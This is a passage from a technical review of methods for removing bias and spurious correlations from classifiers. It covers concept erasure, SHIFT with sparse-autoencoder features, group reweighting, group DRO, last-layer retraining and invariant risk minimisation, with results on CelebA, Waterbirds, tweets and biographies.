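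In the bottom row, nullspace projection almost eliminates the gap between dialects, but only because the classifier is barely better than random guessing, which treats both dialects equally. Judging the repair by the gap alone would therefore mean choosing a nearly useless classifier.

The spectral method's result shows that the collapse was avoidable. Ravfogel and colleagues had also found that, at the 80% link, accuracy fell very little over the first 180 rounds while the gap narrowed a lot. After that, accuracy and the gap both fell faster. The number of rounds therefore matters, and a developer needs test data with dialect labels to choose it well.

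On the biographies, nullspace projection weakened the connection between errors and an occupation's gender make-up more than word deletion did. With averaged word vectors, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43, although the pronouns were still in the text. Accuracy fell by about five points (78.1% to 73.0%), whereas deletion had hardly lowered it. With representations from BERT, a language model from 2018, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% and the root-mean-square gap from 18.4 to 9.5 points. The classifier that used only a list of words improved on both measures.

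### Why removing a linked attribute removes task information

When an attribute and a label go together, the direction that predicts one partly predicts the other. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, separate the two parts. For tweets with equal numbers of happy and sad examples, their formula becomes

$$\text{Cov}(E,Z) = \tfrac12 c_{\text{happy}} + \tfrac12 c_{\text{sad}} + \tfrac14\,(\rho_{\text{happy}}-\rho_{\text{sad}})\,(\mu_{\text{happy}}-\mu_{\text{sad}}).$$

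Here $E$ is the representation, $Z$ is dialect, and the left side is the direction that linear methods remove. Each $c$ is the covariance between $E$ and $Z$ among tweets with the same sentiment, $\rho$ is the share of those tweets in AAE, and $\mu$ is their average representation. The last term points from the average sad tweet to the average happy one. It is zero when dialect and sentiment are not linked, because the two shares are then equal. With an 80% link, the shares differ by 0.6, so removing dialect also removes part of the difference between happy and sad.

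He and colleagues prove that no cleverer choice of direction can avoid this conflict. Suppose a score averages 1 for happy tweets and 0 for sad ones, whatever the dialect. With an 80% link, it averages 0.8 over all AAE tweets and 0.2 over all Standard American English (SAE) tweets, so it reveals dialect. To erase dialect completely, a method has to make these averages equal. One way is to lower every AAE score by 0.6:

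| | Happy | Sad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| SAE | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

AAE and SAE tweets now have the same average score, but the classifier tends to call AAE tweets sad, whereas before the erasure it tended to call them happy. Happy AAE tweets now score only 0.4 above sad SAE tweets, down from 1.0. The only alternatives are to separate happy from sad differently in the two dialects or to give up the information about sentiment.

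He and colleagues also derive how much this costs. Let $a$ be the AUROC within each dialect and $\beta$ the difference between the dialects in the share of happy tweets. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC for happy AAE tweets against sad SAE tweets is

$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a=0.90$ and $\beta=0.6$, this is 0.70. For happy SAE tweets against sad AAE tweets, $1-\beta$ becomes $1+\beta$ and the result is 0.98. Pairs of the harder kind make up 64% of all pairs on linked data, so the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.77. On balanced data, it falls only to 0.87, which may be one reason why the spectral method cost so little accuracy in Shao and colleagues' balanced test.

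The same reversal occurs in hospital data. He and colleagues, who aimed to protect patients' privacy rather than make a classifier fairer, used 19,237 chest X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which is used to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They applied LEACE, a standard method that makes the average representation the same with and without the attribute while changing the data as little as possible. A linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Before the erasure, the classifier detected collapsed lungs better in images with a tube than in those without (0.949 against 0.886), but afterwards it detected them worse (0.614 against 0.808).

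A nonlinear classifier lost only 0.021, so most of the information about collapsed lungs remained in a form that linear classifiers could not use. Much of the information about tubes also remained. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC of a nonlinear predictor of the tube fell from 0.870 to 0.771.

### Erasing within each label

The conflict disappears if the method removes only the differences between people with the same label. For the tweets, this means removing the two $c$ terms and keeping the term that the link creates. On the X-rays, He and colleagues' version brought the linear AUROC back up to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Removing only these differences also suits biographies, because it linearly approximates equalised odds, the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived for cases where the label shapes the text.

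In their experiments on tweets and biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues had already trained each predictor on examples with a single, randomly chosen label. The conflict that He and colleagues describe therefore can't fully explain why the tweet classifier performed near chance. A more likely cause is the number of directions removed, some of which also carried information about sentiment.

The within-label approach needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute. In each training run on the X-rays, He and colleagues had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung from which to estimate one of the two directions. A developer whose data contained very few female attorneys would face the same problem. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, the method reduced the loss substantially only where the two attributes were strongly linked, and the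 average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose a projection that removes the attribute's direction while keeping the covariance between the representation and the label. They trained BERT to recognise professors' biographies, strengthened the link between being a professor and being male, and tested on data without the link. As the link grew stronger, their method kept more overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE or the spectral method. This advantage disappears if a developer retrains the final linear layer without a penalty on large weights, because they prove that all projections that remove the same direction then lead to identical predictions.

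Better nonlinear erasure would not resolve the conflict either. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure (2025)* describes the problem as largely open, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering (2026)* has since offered a method with guarantees under stated assumptions. The method aims to make the representation independent of the attribute across the whole population. He et al. prove that when the attribute and label are linked, no useful score from such a representation can also be independent of the attribute among people with the same label.

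### Switching off features by hand

All these methods need examples labelled with the attribute, and they work least well when the link between the attribute and the label is strong. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a method called SHIFT in the extreme case, where the link has no exceptions. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and occupation fit these labels equally well, so the training data doesn't favour either.

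The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On a balanced test with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, its accuracy was 61.9% overall and only 24.4% for its worst group. It labelled men as professors and women as nurses in 87.4% of cases. These figures imply that it was right for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, who fitted the training pattern, and about 24% of the female professors and male nurses, who didn't.

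SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can often tell what a feature responds to. One might be active on female pronouns and another on medical terms. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep the most influential ones.
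2. Have a person look at each of these features, including the passages that activate it and the words that it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still off.

Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. The table compares the results on the balanced test.

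| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst group | Answers that match gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

With retraining, SHIFT performed close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labelled examples that broke the link between gender and profession. Retraining could have restored the reliance on gender, since the data still contained only male professors and female nurses, but it mostly didn't. Having people choose which features to remove worked at least as well as choosing them automatically using the balanced labels. Using individual neurons instead of features worked poorly,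 because people could rarely tell what a neuron represented.

The method needs sparse autoencoders for the specific model, and these take a lot of compute to train. It also can't remove anything the autoencoders miss, and in these experiments they left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal vectors unexplained.

### Would deleting the words have been enough?

The experiment may have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on an online forum, reports that a much simpler repair works equally well. The repair deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, then trains a linear classifier on representations from an early layer of Pythia-70M. On the balanced test, the classifier's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group.

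The post also argues that SHIFT was close to word deletion. Ten of the 55 features came from the point where the model converts words into vectors, before it combines their meanings. Switching off only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, nearly as good as switching off all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

The comparison slightly favours deletion, because a developer without balanced data would have no test score to show that the early layer was better. At the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached an accuracy of only 86.5%, below SHIFT with retraining. Even so, this experiment can't establish that SHIFT is worth the extra work.

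Deletion succeeded here, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues still found gaps after deleting similar words. One likely reason is that nurses and professors do very different work, so the faint traces of gender that remain have little effect. They matter more for similar occupations, such as surgeons and physicians. A similar pair, such as attorneys and paralegals, would therefore have been a harder test for both methods.

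In a reply to the post, Marks agreed that deletion matches SHIFT on this task. The experiment still showed that switching off features removes enough information for the method to work as intended, which was not certain beforehand. But Marks acknowledged that SHIFT might have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. Marks saw only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

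Marks also pointed out that a developer can delete words only after noticing that they are a problem, whereas someone who inspects a classifier's features may discover a link that nobody had suspected. This advantage over deletion is plausible and potentially the most valuable one, but the nurse and professor experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers had created the link themselves and knew what to look for. A better test would hide a link in the training data and ask people who had not seen the data to find it.

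### Reducing stereotypes without losing recognition

Some systems need to use gender or race in one context and ignore it in another. A language model should call a waitress "she" without presuming that a plumber is "he". Holstege and colleagues measured how much factual gender and occupational stereotypes each multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama 3 8B, an open language model. A multiplier of 1 means no effect. LEACE reduced the multiplier for stereotypes from 3.98 to 0.88, but also reduced the one for factual gender from 19.02 to 7.68. Their own method reduced the first to 0.82 and the second only to 13.43.

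Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to separate demographic knowledge from stereotyping by switching off sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They asked the model to assign a gender or race to each of 400 names, a task where demographic knowledge is useful, and to each of 41 professions, where an answer can only reflect a stereotype or a statistical pattern. They measured stereotyping by how far the answers for each profession departed from an even split.

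Switching off features that strongly affected the model's answers about names gave the best results. For gender, this reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition. For race, it reduced stereotyping by 34.2%, with a 2.1% loss in recognition. The method therefore reduced stereotyping with little or no loss in name recognition, but much of the stereotyping remained, especially for gender.

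The effect varied widely between professions, which the averages don't show. Switching off the race features moved the answers for engineers and sheriffs much closer to an even split, but moved those for janitors and carpenters further away. The choice of features also mattered. When Shan and Mueller switched off only the features that both affected the answers and were correlated with race, racial stereotyping rose by more than 95% in some cases.

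These experiments don't involve a classifier trained on linked data, so they can't show whether the same intervention would prevent errors when a link reverses. A method that works for one attribute can also fail for another. Shan and Mueller prompted the model for the level of education each profession requires and compared its answers with American employment statistics. Switching off the features that most affected these answers increased the mismatch by 75.5%, because the model began to output "bachelor's degree" for professions with quite different requirements. Switching off features chosen by correlation instead reduced the mismatch by about 31%.

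## Does balancing the groups or training for the worst group help?

Erasure removes gender or dialect from the information a classifier uses. A developer can instead leave the attribute in place and change the training data so that the attribute no longer predicts the label. With biographies, that means giving extra weight to female attorneys and male paralegals, or discarding some of the male attorneys and female paralegals. Either way, the developer has to know the occupation and gender of everyone in the training data.

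### Weights for a 95/5 table

Consider again the 1,000 invented biographies in which 95% of people follow the link. Reweighting multiplies each example's error by a weight before training minimises the average. If $n$ is the number of examples and $n_g$ the number in group $g$, the four groups count equally when

$$w_g = \frac{n}{4\,n_g}.$$

Downsampling instead discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest.

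| Group | Biographies | Weight | Total weight | Kept by downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male attorneys | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 25 |
| Female attorneys | 25 | 10 | 250 | 25 |
| Male paralegals | 25 | 10 | 250 | 25 |
| Female paralegals | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 25 |

Each person who breaks the link now counts 19 times as much as each person who follows it. In the log-odds formula, the adjustment for gender was log 19, so these weights cancel it exactly. If men and women in the same occupation do the same kinds of work, the best predictor for the weighted data ignores gender.

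The weights add no new information, however. Only 25 female attorneys supply a quarter of the total weight, so a few unusual biographies can have a large influence. By a standard formula from survey statistics, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 1,000 weighted biographies have an effective sample size of about 190, compared with 100 after downsampling.

Reweighting looks better by that count, but it can have little effect on a network with enough parameters to fit every training example almost perfectly, because multiplying an error of nearly zero by 10 still leaves it close to zero. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) describe the extreme case in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. When a linear classifier can separate the classes and nothing limits its training, it ends up at the same boundary whatever the weights. Reweighting therefore depends on regularisation,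 which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large parameters or stopping early. Downsampling depends on regularisation much less because it changes which examples the boundary has to fit. Across four datasets, using only weak regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with downsampling.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason discarding data can help. It analyses classifiers that maximise the margin between classes. A large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary towards the small group. The paper proves that equalising the group sizes lowers worst-group error when extreme examples are fairly common.

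### CelebA and Waterbirds

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs mentioned earlier, the task is to recognise blond hair and the protected attribute is gender as it appears in the picture. Waterbirds has no demographic attribute. Sagawa and colleagues made it by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes, so that 95% of the training images show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. The test counts below come from Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*.

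| Group | Training images | Weight | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 0.57 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 0.61 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 1.8 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 29 | 180 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21 | 642 |

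In CelebA, the link between gender and hair color puts only one group, blond men, at a serious disadvantage, whereas the attorney example had two such groups. Men are 48% of the people without blond hair but only 6% of those with it. Knowing that someone is a man therefore divides the odds that they are blond by about eight, while knowing that someone is a woman less than doubles them. Blond hair is also the rarer label, at 15% of the photographs, which makes a classifier even less likely to predict it.

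### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights use a group's size as a stand-in for how badly the classifier will treat it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to how well each group is doing. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average error with the largest group error:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

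Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of error on one example. The algorithm keeps a share $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal shares. At every step it draws an example from some group $g$ and makes two changes:

1. It multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.
2. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

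If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the loss stays at 1.05 for female attorneys and male paralegals and 0.05 for everyone else, then after ten draws from each group, the two groups with the higher loss have a share of 37% each and the other two have 13% each. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for the people classified after training.

With the usual settings for an image network, group DRO and standard training had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 41.1%. Both networks had fitted practically every training photograph, so no group had a large training loss for group DRO to reduce. The errors on blond men appeared only in new photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for standard training under the same penalty.

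They then compared both methods with reweighting, tuning the penalty and the stopping point for each.

| Training | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 47.8% | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Reweighting | 92.9% | 83.3% | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from reweighting alone. Group DRO's further 5.6 points on CelebA amount to about ten photographs, if blond men are the worst group for both methods. On a third dataset, however, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, reweighting did slightly worse than standard training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

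A two-point drop in average accuracy means about 400 extra errors on CelebA's 19,962 test photographs, while group DRO classifies at least 74 more of the 180 blond men correctly. The method thus replaces errors concentrated on one small group with a larger number spread over everyone else. Some loss of average accuracy is unavoidable, because gender helps to predict hair colour in these photographs. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

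Yang and colleagues also found that, on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of examples given a label that really have it. This could happen in CelebA because few of the men are blond. If a classifier recognised 160 of the 180 blond men but also called 5% of the other men blond, only about 30% of the men it called blond would actually be blond.

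Models can still overfit the smallest groups even with strong regularisation. In one Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups more weight in training by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is chosen by experiment. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

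### Choosing the model also takes group labels

Every method has settings to choose, including when to stop training. Developers usually compare the options on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The last column of the table shows how much worst-group accuracy fell when they chose by average accuracy instead, which needs no group labels.

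| Training | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four datasets | Loss if chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% | 15.6 points |
| Reweighting by label only | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 13.1 points |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% | 17.2 points |
| Downsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 10.4 points |
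| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 14.9 points |

Standard training scored 79.7% on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues'. Both teams used worst-group accuracy to choose among their models, so the difference is most likely because Idrissi and colleagues tried a wider range of settings. A robust method can easily look better than it is if its inventors tune standard training less carefully. On average, group DRO beat well-tuned standard training by 7 points, but each of these methods lost more than that when the validation set had no group labels. Downsampling came within 2 points of group DRO and trained seven times as fast.

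Yang and colleagues found a partial substitute for validation data labelled by gender. They compared models by each one's accuracy on the label it classified least accurately. Across six datasets, the models chosen this way had worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below for models chosen by overall accuracy. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

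This substitute suits CelebA, where a model that does badly on blond men also tends to do badly on blond people in general. It would fail for the attorneys and paralegals because the mixed classifier scores 95.1% on both occupations in the linked set, so it would still narrowly beat the classifier that ignores gender.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network's representation already contains enough information about hair colour, its reliance on gender may lie mostly in how the last layer weighs that information. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed a repair on this basis, called deep feature reweighting:

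1. Train the network in the standard way on the linked data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples with known groups and draw the same number from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to the representations of these examples.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random draws and average the results.

Only the held-out examples need group labels. The smallest group in CelebA's validation set is 182 blond men, so a balanced sample of the four groups contains 728 photographs, compared with the 162,770 that group DRO uses. If only hair colour were known, someone would still have to check all 3,056 photographs of blond people to find those 182 men.

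Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to find the source of group DRO's benefit. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new last layers, the two networks reached 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets, no special training method beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had new last layers. Standard training had therefore taught the networks the relevant features about as well as the special methods had, and the original difference came mostly from how the last layer weighted those features.

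The choice of network mattered more. ConvNeXt, a newer image network, reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with standard training and then a newly trained last layer.

Other results are less encouraging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could help the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues found that balancing the last layer's training raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where spurious correlation was the main problem, but brought no gain where one population was rare regardless of label. That situation resembles the call centre with too few recordings of accent B, where learning a good representation requires more data.

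### Guessing who is disadvantaged

Several methods try to avoid needing group labels by looking for the training examples that a model relying on a shortcut would misclassify. The best known is Just Train Twice, from 2021. A developer trains a first model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times (Idrissi and colleagues tried between 4 and 100 repeats). The method relies on the first model learning easy cues early, so that its mistakes are mostly blond men or waterbirds on land.

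Just Train Twice still requires choosing how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. In results that Luo and colleagues collected, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when these choices were made using a validation set with group labels. Without such a set, it reached 40.6%, below the 44.6% of their own standard model. Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method with group labels and found no benefit from Just Train Twice on CelebA, where it scored 75.6% and standard training scored 79.7%.

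A method from August 2026 doesn't require choosing when to stop training the first model. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a standard model fully on Waterbirds, then blurred each training image and noted whether the model's prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the images in the two groups that break the link between bird and background, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar then split the images of each bird type by whether the prediction changed, and trained a new model by sampling equally from the four resulting sets.

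| Waterbirds test accuracy | Standard training | Balanced with guessed groups | Balanced with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land (worst group) | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Overall | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

Overall accuracy rises because half of each type of bird in the test set breaks the link, unlike in the training data.

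Only 169 of the 462 images that Kumar's test flagged broke the link, but even these imperfect guesses weaken it. Based on the reported detection rates, waterbirds on land rise from 5% to about 26% of the waterbirds used to train the new model, and landbirds on water rise from 5% to about 18% of the landbirds. With true labels, both would be 50%. In the experiments on attorneys and paralegals, a 75% link did far less damage than a 95% one, so weakening the link this much could plausibly bring most of the benefit.

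Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies ordinary images by a general rule and memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on them fragile. Blurring may also work simply because it destroys a bird's details but leaves the background colours, so a network that had learned both would rely on the background. If so, the test would find exceptions only where the shortcut survives blurring better than the relevant feature does. The experiment can't settle this, since Kumar used one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur.

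Two other methods from 2026 combine guessing the groups with refitting the last layer. SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, groups the training images by visual similarity and trains an image generator to produce more of the rare kinds. It then refits the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Most of the improvement on CelebA came from refitting. The extra training images alone raised worst-group accuracy only from 44.6% to 49.8%, while refitting the original network's last layer on generated images raised it to as much as 82.6%.

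*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) selects the validation images with the largest losses for each label. It then alters the representations of some training images until a last layer trained on them does better on the selected validation images. These steps need no group labels, but the researchers used group labels to choose the settings.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
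|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 73.2% | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| New last layer | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| HSFM | Validation | 93.1% | 89.2% | 90.6% |
| SAGE | Nowhere | 89.5% | 85.7% | 90.1% |

These figures come from different experiments. HSFM's CelebA figure comes from training data with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, which makes the task easier for blond men. Even so, methods without group labels have largely caught up on these two datasets. On CelebA, the 2.6-point gap between SAGE and a new last layer fitted to real labelled photographs amounts to about five more blond men classified correctly. All the repaired classifiers still had lower average accuracy on CelebA than the standard one.

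It is less clear that SAGE would find groups in other data. Men and women look different enough in photographs that sorting by visual similarity tends to separate them. Sorting attorneys' biographies by similarity might separate fields of law more readily than genders, and balancing those fields would not necessarily balance gender.

### Results across many datasets

Two older comparisons tested whether any of these methods works consistently. In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. Without group labels for training or validation, standard training had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9%. Fitting a new last layer did best, at 66.2%. Just Train Twice scored 60.1%, and another method that guesses which examples are disadvantaged scored 52.9%.

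Without group labels, methods designed to balance groups can only balance the labels. On CelebA, balancing the labels alone raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%, because blond men are hard to classify partly due to the rarity of blond hair. The algorithms improved results on datasets with spurious correlations or rare labels. They helped little when one population was rare, and not at all when the test set contained kinds of examples missing from training.

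Han and colleagues had compared eight methods a year earlier, on the same varied mixes of tweets and biographies they had used to test standard training: downsampling, reweighting, two kinds of adversarial training, iterative nullspace projection and three methods that even out the groups' losses during training. No method was best in every test. When 90% of the training tweets were happy, reweighting and one of the methods that even out losses had the best balance of accuracy and fairness. On the biographies, adversarial training reduced the gender gaps most, perhaps because it doesn't use the label, so the number of occupations doesn't affect it.

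Downsampling did poorly on the biographies because it discarded too much data. Han and colleagues balanced men and women within each occupation while keeping the occupations in their original proportions. The training data contain 2,567 dietitians, of whom only 183 are men, so a balanced set can hold at most 366 dietitians, or 14% of the original number. Keeping the proportions means cutting every other occupation to 14% as well. One of the methods that even out the loss across groups stopped working completely when a group had almost no examples.

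More detailed groups make this worse. Two genders and 28 occupations give 56 groups, and adding five racial categories would give 280. The training data contain only 88 female rappers, and dividing them by race would leave some groups with few or no people.

### Balancing the wrong groups

Balancing men and women in the training data may not close an accuracy gap between them, because the classifier may be using a shortcut other than gender. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for diagnosing chest X-rays that was less accurate for one sex. Balancing the sexes in its training data did not help. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and heart monitor wires, which the system used as shortcuts and which were not equally common in men and women.

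Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In CelebA, the label was blond hair, the shortcut was gender, and the further attribute was whether the person was smiling. The link between hair and gender held for 95% of people with one expression and 80% of those with the other. A model that relied on gender could therefore be more accurate for one expression than for the other, even though smiling was not the shortcut.

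They then applied four repair methods with different definitions of the groups. The table shows results for two of them, group DRO and balanced sampling, on test data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The results are averaged over the four datasets and compare the two populations that the further attribute defines, such as smiling and unsmiling people.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off population | Gap between the populations |
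|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Further attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Further attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing hair colour against gender narrowed the gap between smiling and unsmiling people more than balancing smiling did. Smiling and unsmiling people were already equally common, so balancing them changed nothing, and the link between hair and gender still held for 87.5% of the training data. Balancing hair colour against gender removed that link, which was most of the reason for the gap.

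Across all four repair methods, grouping by the further attribute gave worse overall results than standard training in 10 of 16 experiments. For group DRO and balanced sampling, the drop was small and often within the variation between training runs. One of the methods that alter the model itself had a larger drop, of up to 0.14 in AUROC.

Mistakes in the group labels did less damage than choosing the wrong attribute. When Alloula and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels for the shortcut groups, the benefit of group DRO and balanced sampling began to shrink above 10% corruption, but both methods still beat standard training at 50%. A developer who had to infer gender from first names could therefore tolerate quite a few errors, as long as gender was the shortcut.

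## Can a classifier be made robust when balanced data or retraining is unavailable?

To balance the groups, a developer has to know which attribute is the shortcut and have enough examples that break its link to the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) still retrains the classifier, but it uses information about where the data came from instead of labels for the attribute. Counterfactual test-time augmentation leaves the classifier unchanged and edits each input before classification.

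### A penalty for links that vary

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that a spurious correlation often varies in strength between sources of data. Cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, but their shape is the same in both. Developers usually shuffle such collections together, which destroys this information. IRM keeps them apart as separate environments and looks for a score that means the same thing in all of them, so that a score corresponding to a 90% chance that someone is a paralegal in one environment corresponds to a 90% chance in the others.

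The practical version adds a penalty to the usual training error. Let $f$ be the classifier's log-odds and $R_e(f)$ its average error in environment $e$. Multiply every score by a number $w$. If the classifier is already optimal in that environment, a small change in $w$ away from 1 cannot reduce the error, so the slope of the error at $w=1$ is zero. IRM penalises the square of that slope:

$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \gamma \left( \left.\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

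The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier $w$ serves only to measure the slope, and training never changes it.

Suppose gender matches occupation for 80% of people in one environment and 90% in another, while a person's work description indicates the right occupation 75% of the time in both. The table compares a classifier that uses only gender with one that uses only the work description. Each classifier's scores minimise its error on the pooled data, and $\gamma$ is 100.

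| Classifier uses | Error, both environments | Slope at 80% | Slope at 90% | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | +0.087 | −0.087 | 1.50 | 2.35 |
| Work | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |

Standard training selects the gender classifier because it has the lower error. This classifier is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so scaling up its scores would raise the loss in the first and lower it in the second. These two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so standard training leaves the scores unchanged. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, which prevents them from cancelling and gives the work-based classifier the better value on the IRM objective.

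If gender instead matched occupation for 85% of people in both environments, both slopes would be zero and the classifier would again rely on gender. Environments with identical links, such as those produced by splitting one dataset at random, therefore don't help IRM. Splitting the dataset by some other variable can make the links differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that an arbitrary choice may create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relationship. Minimising the error in the worst environment would not help either. They prove that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors, and gender is the better predictor in any mixture of the 80% and 90% environments.

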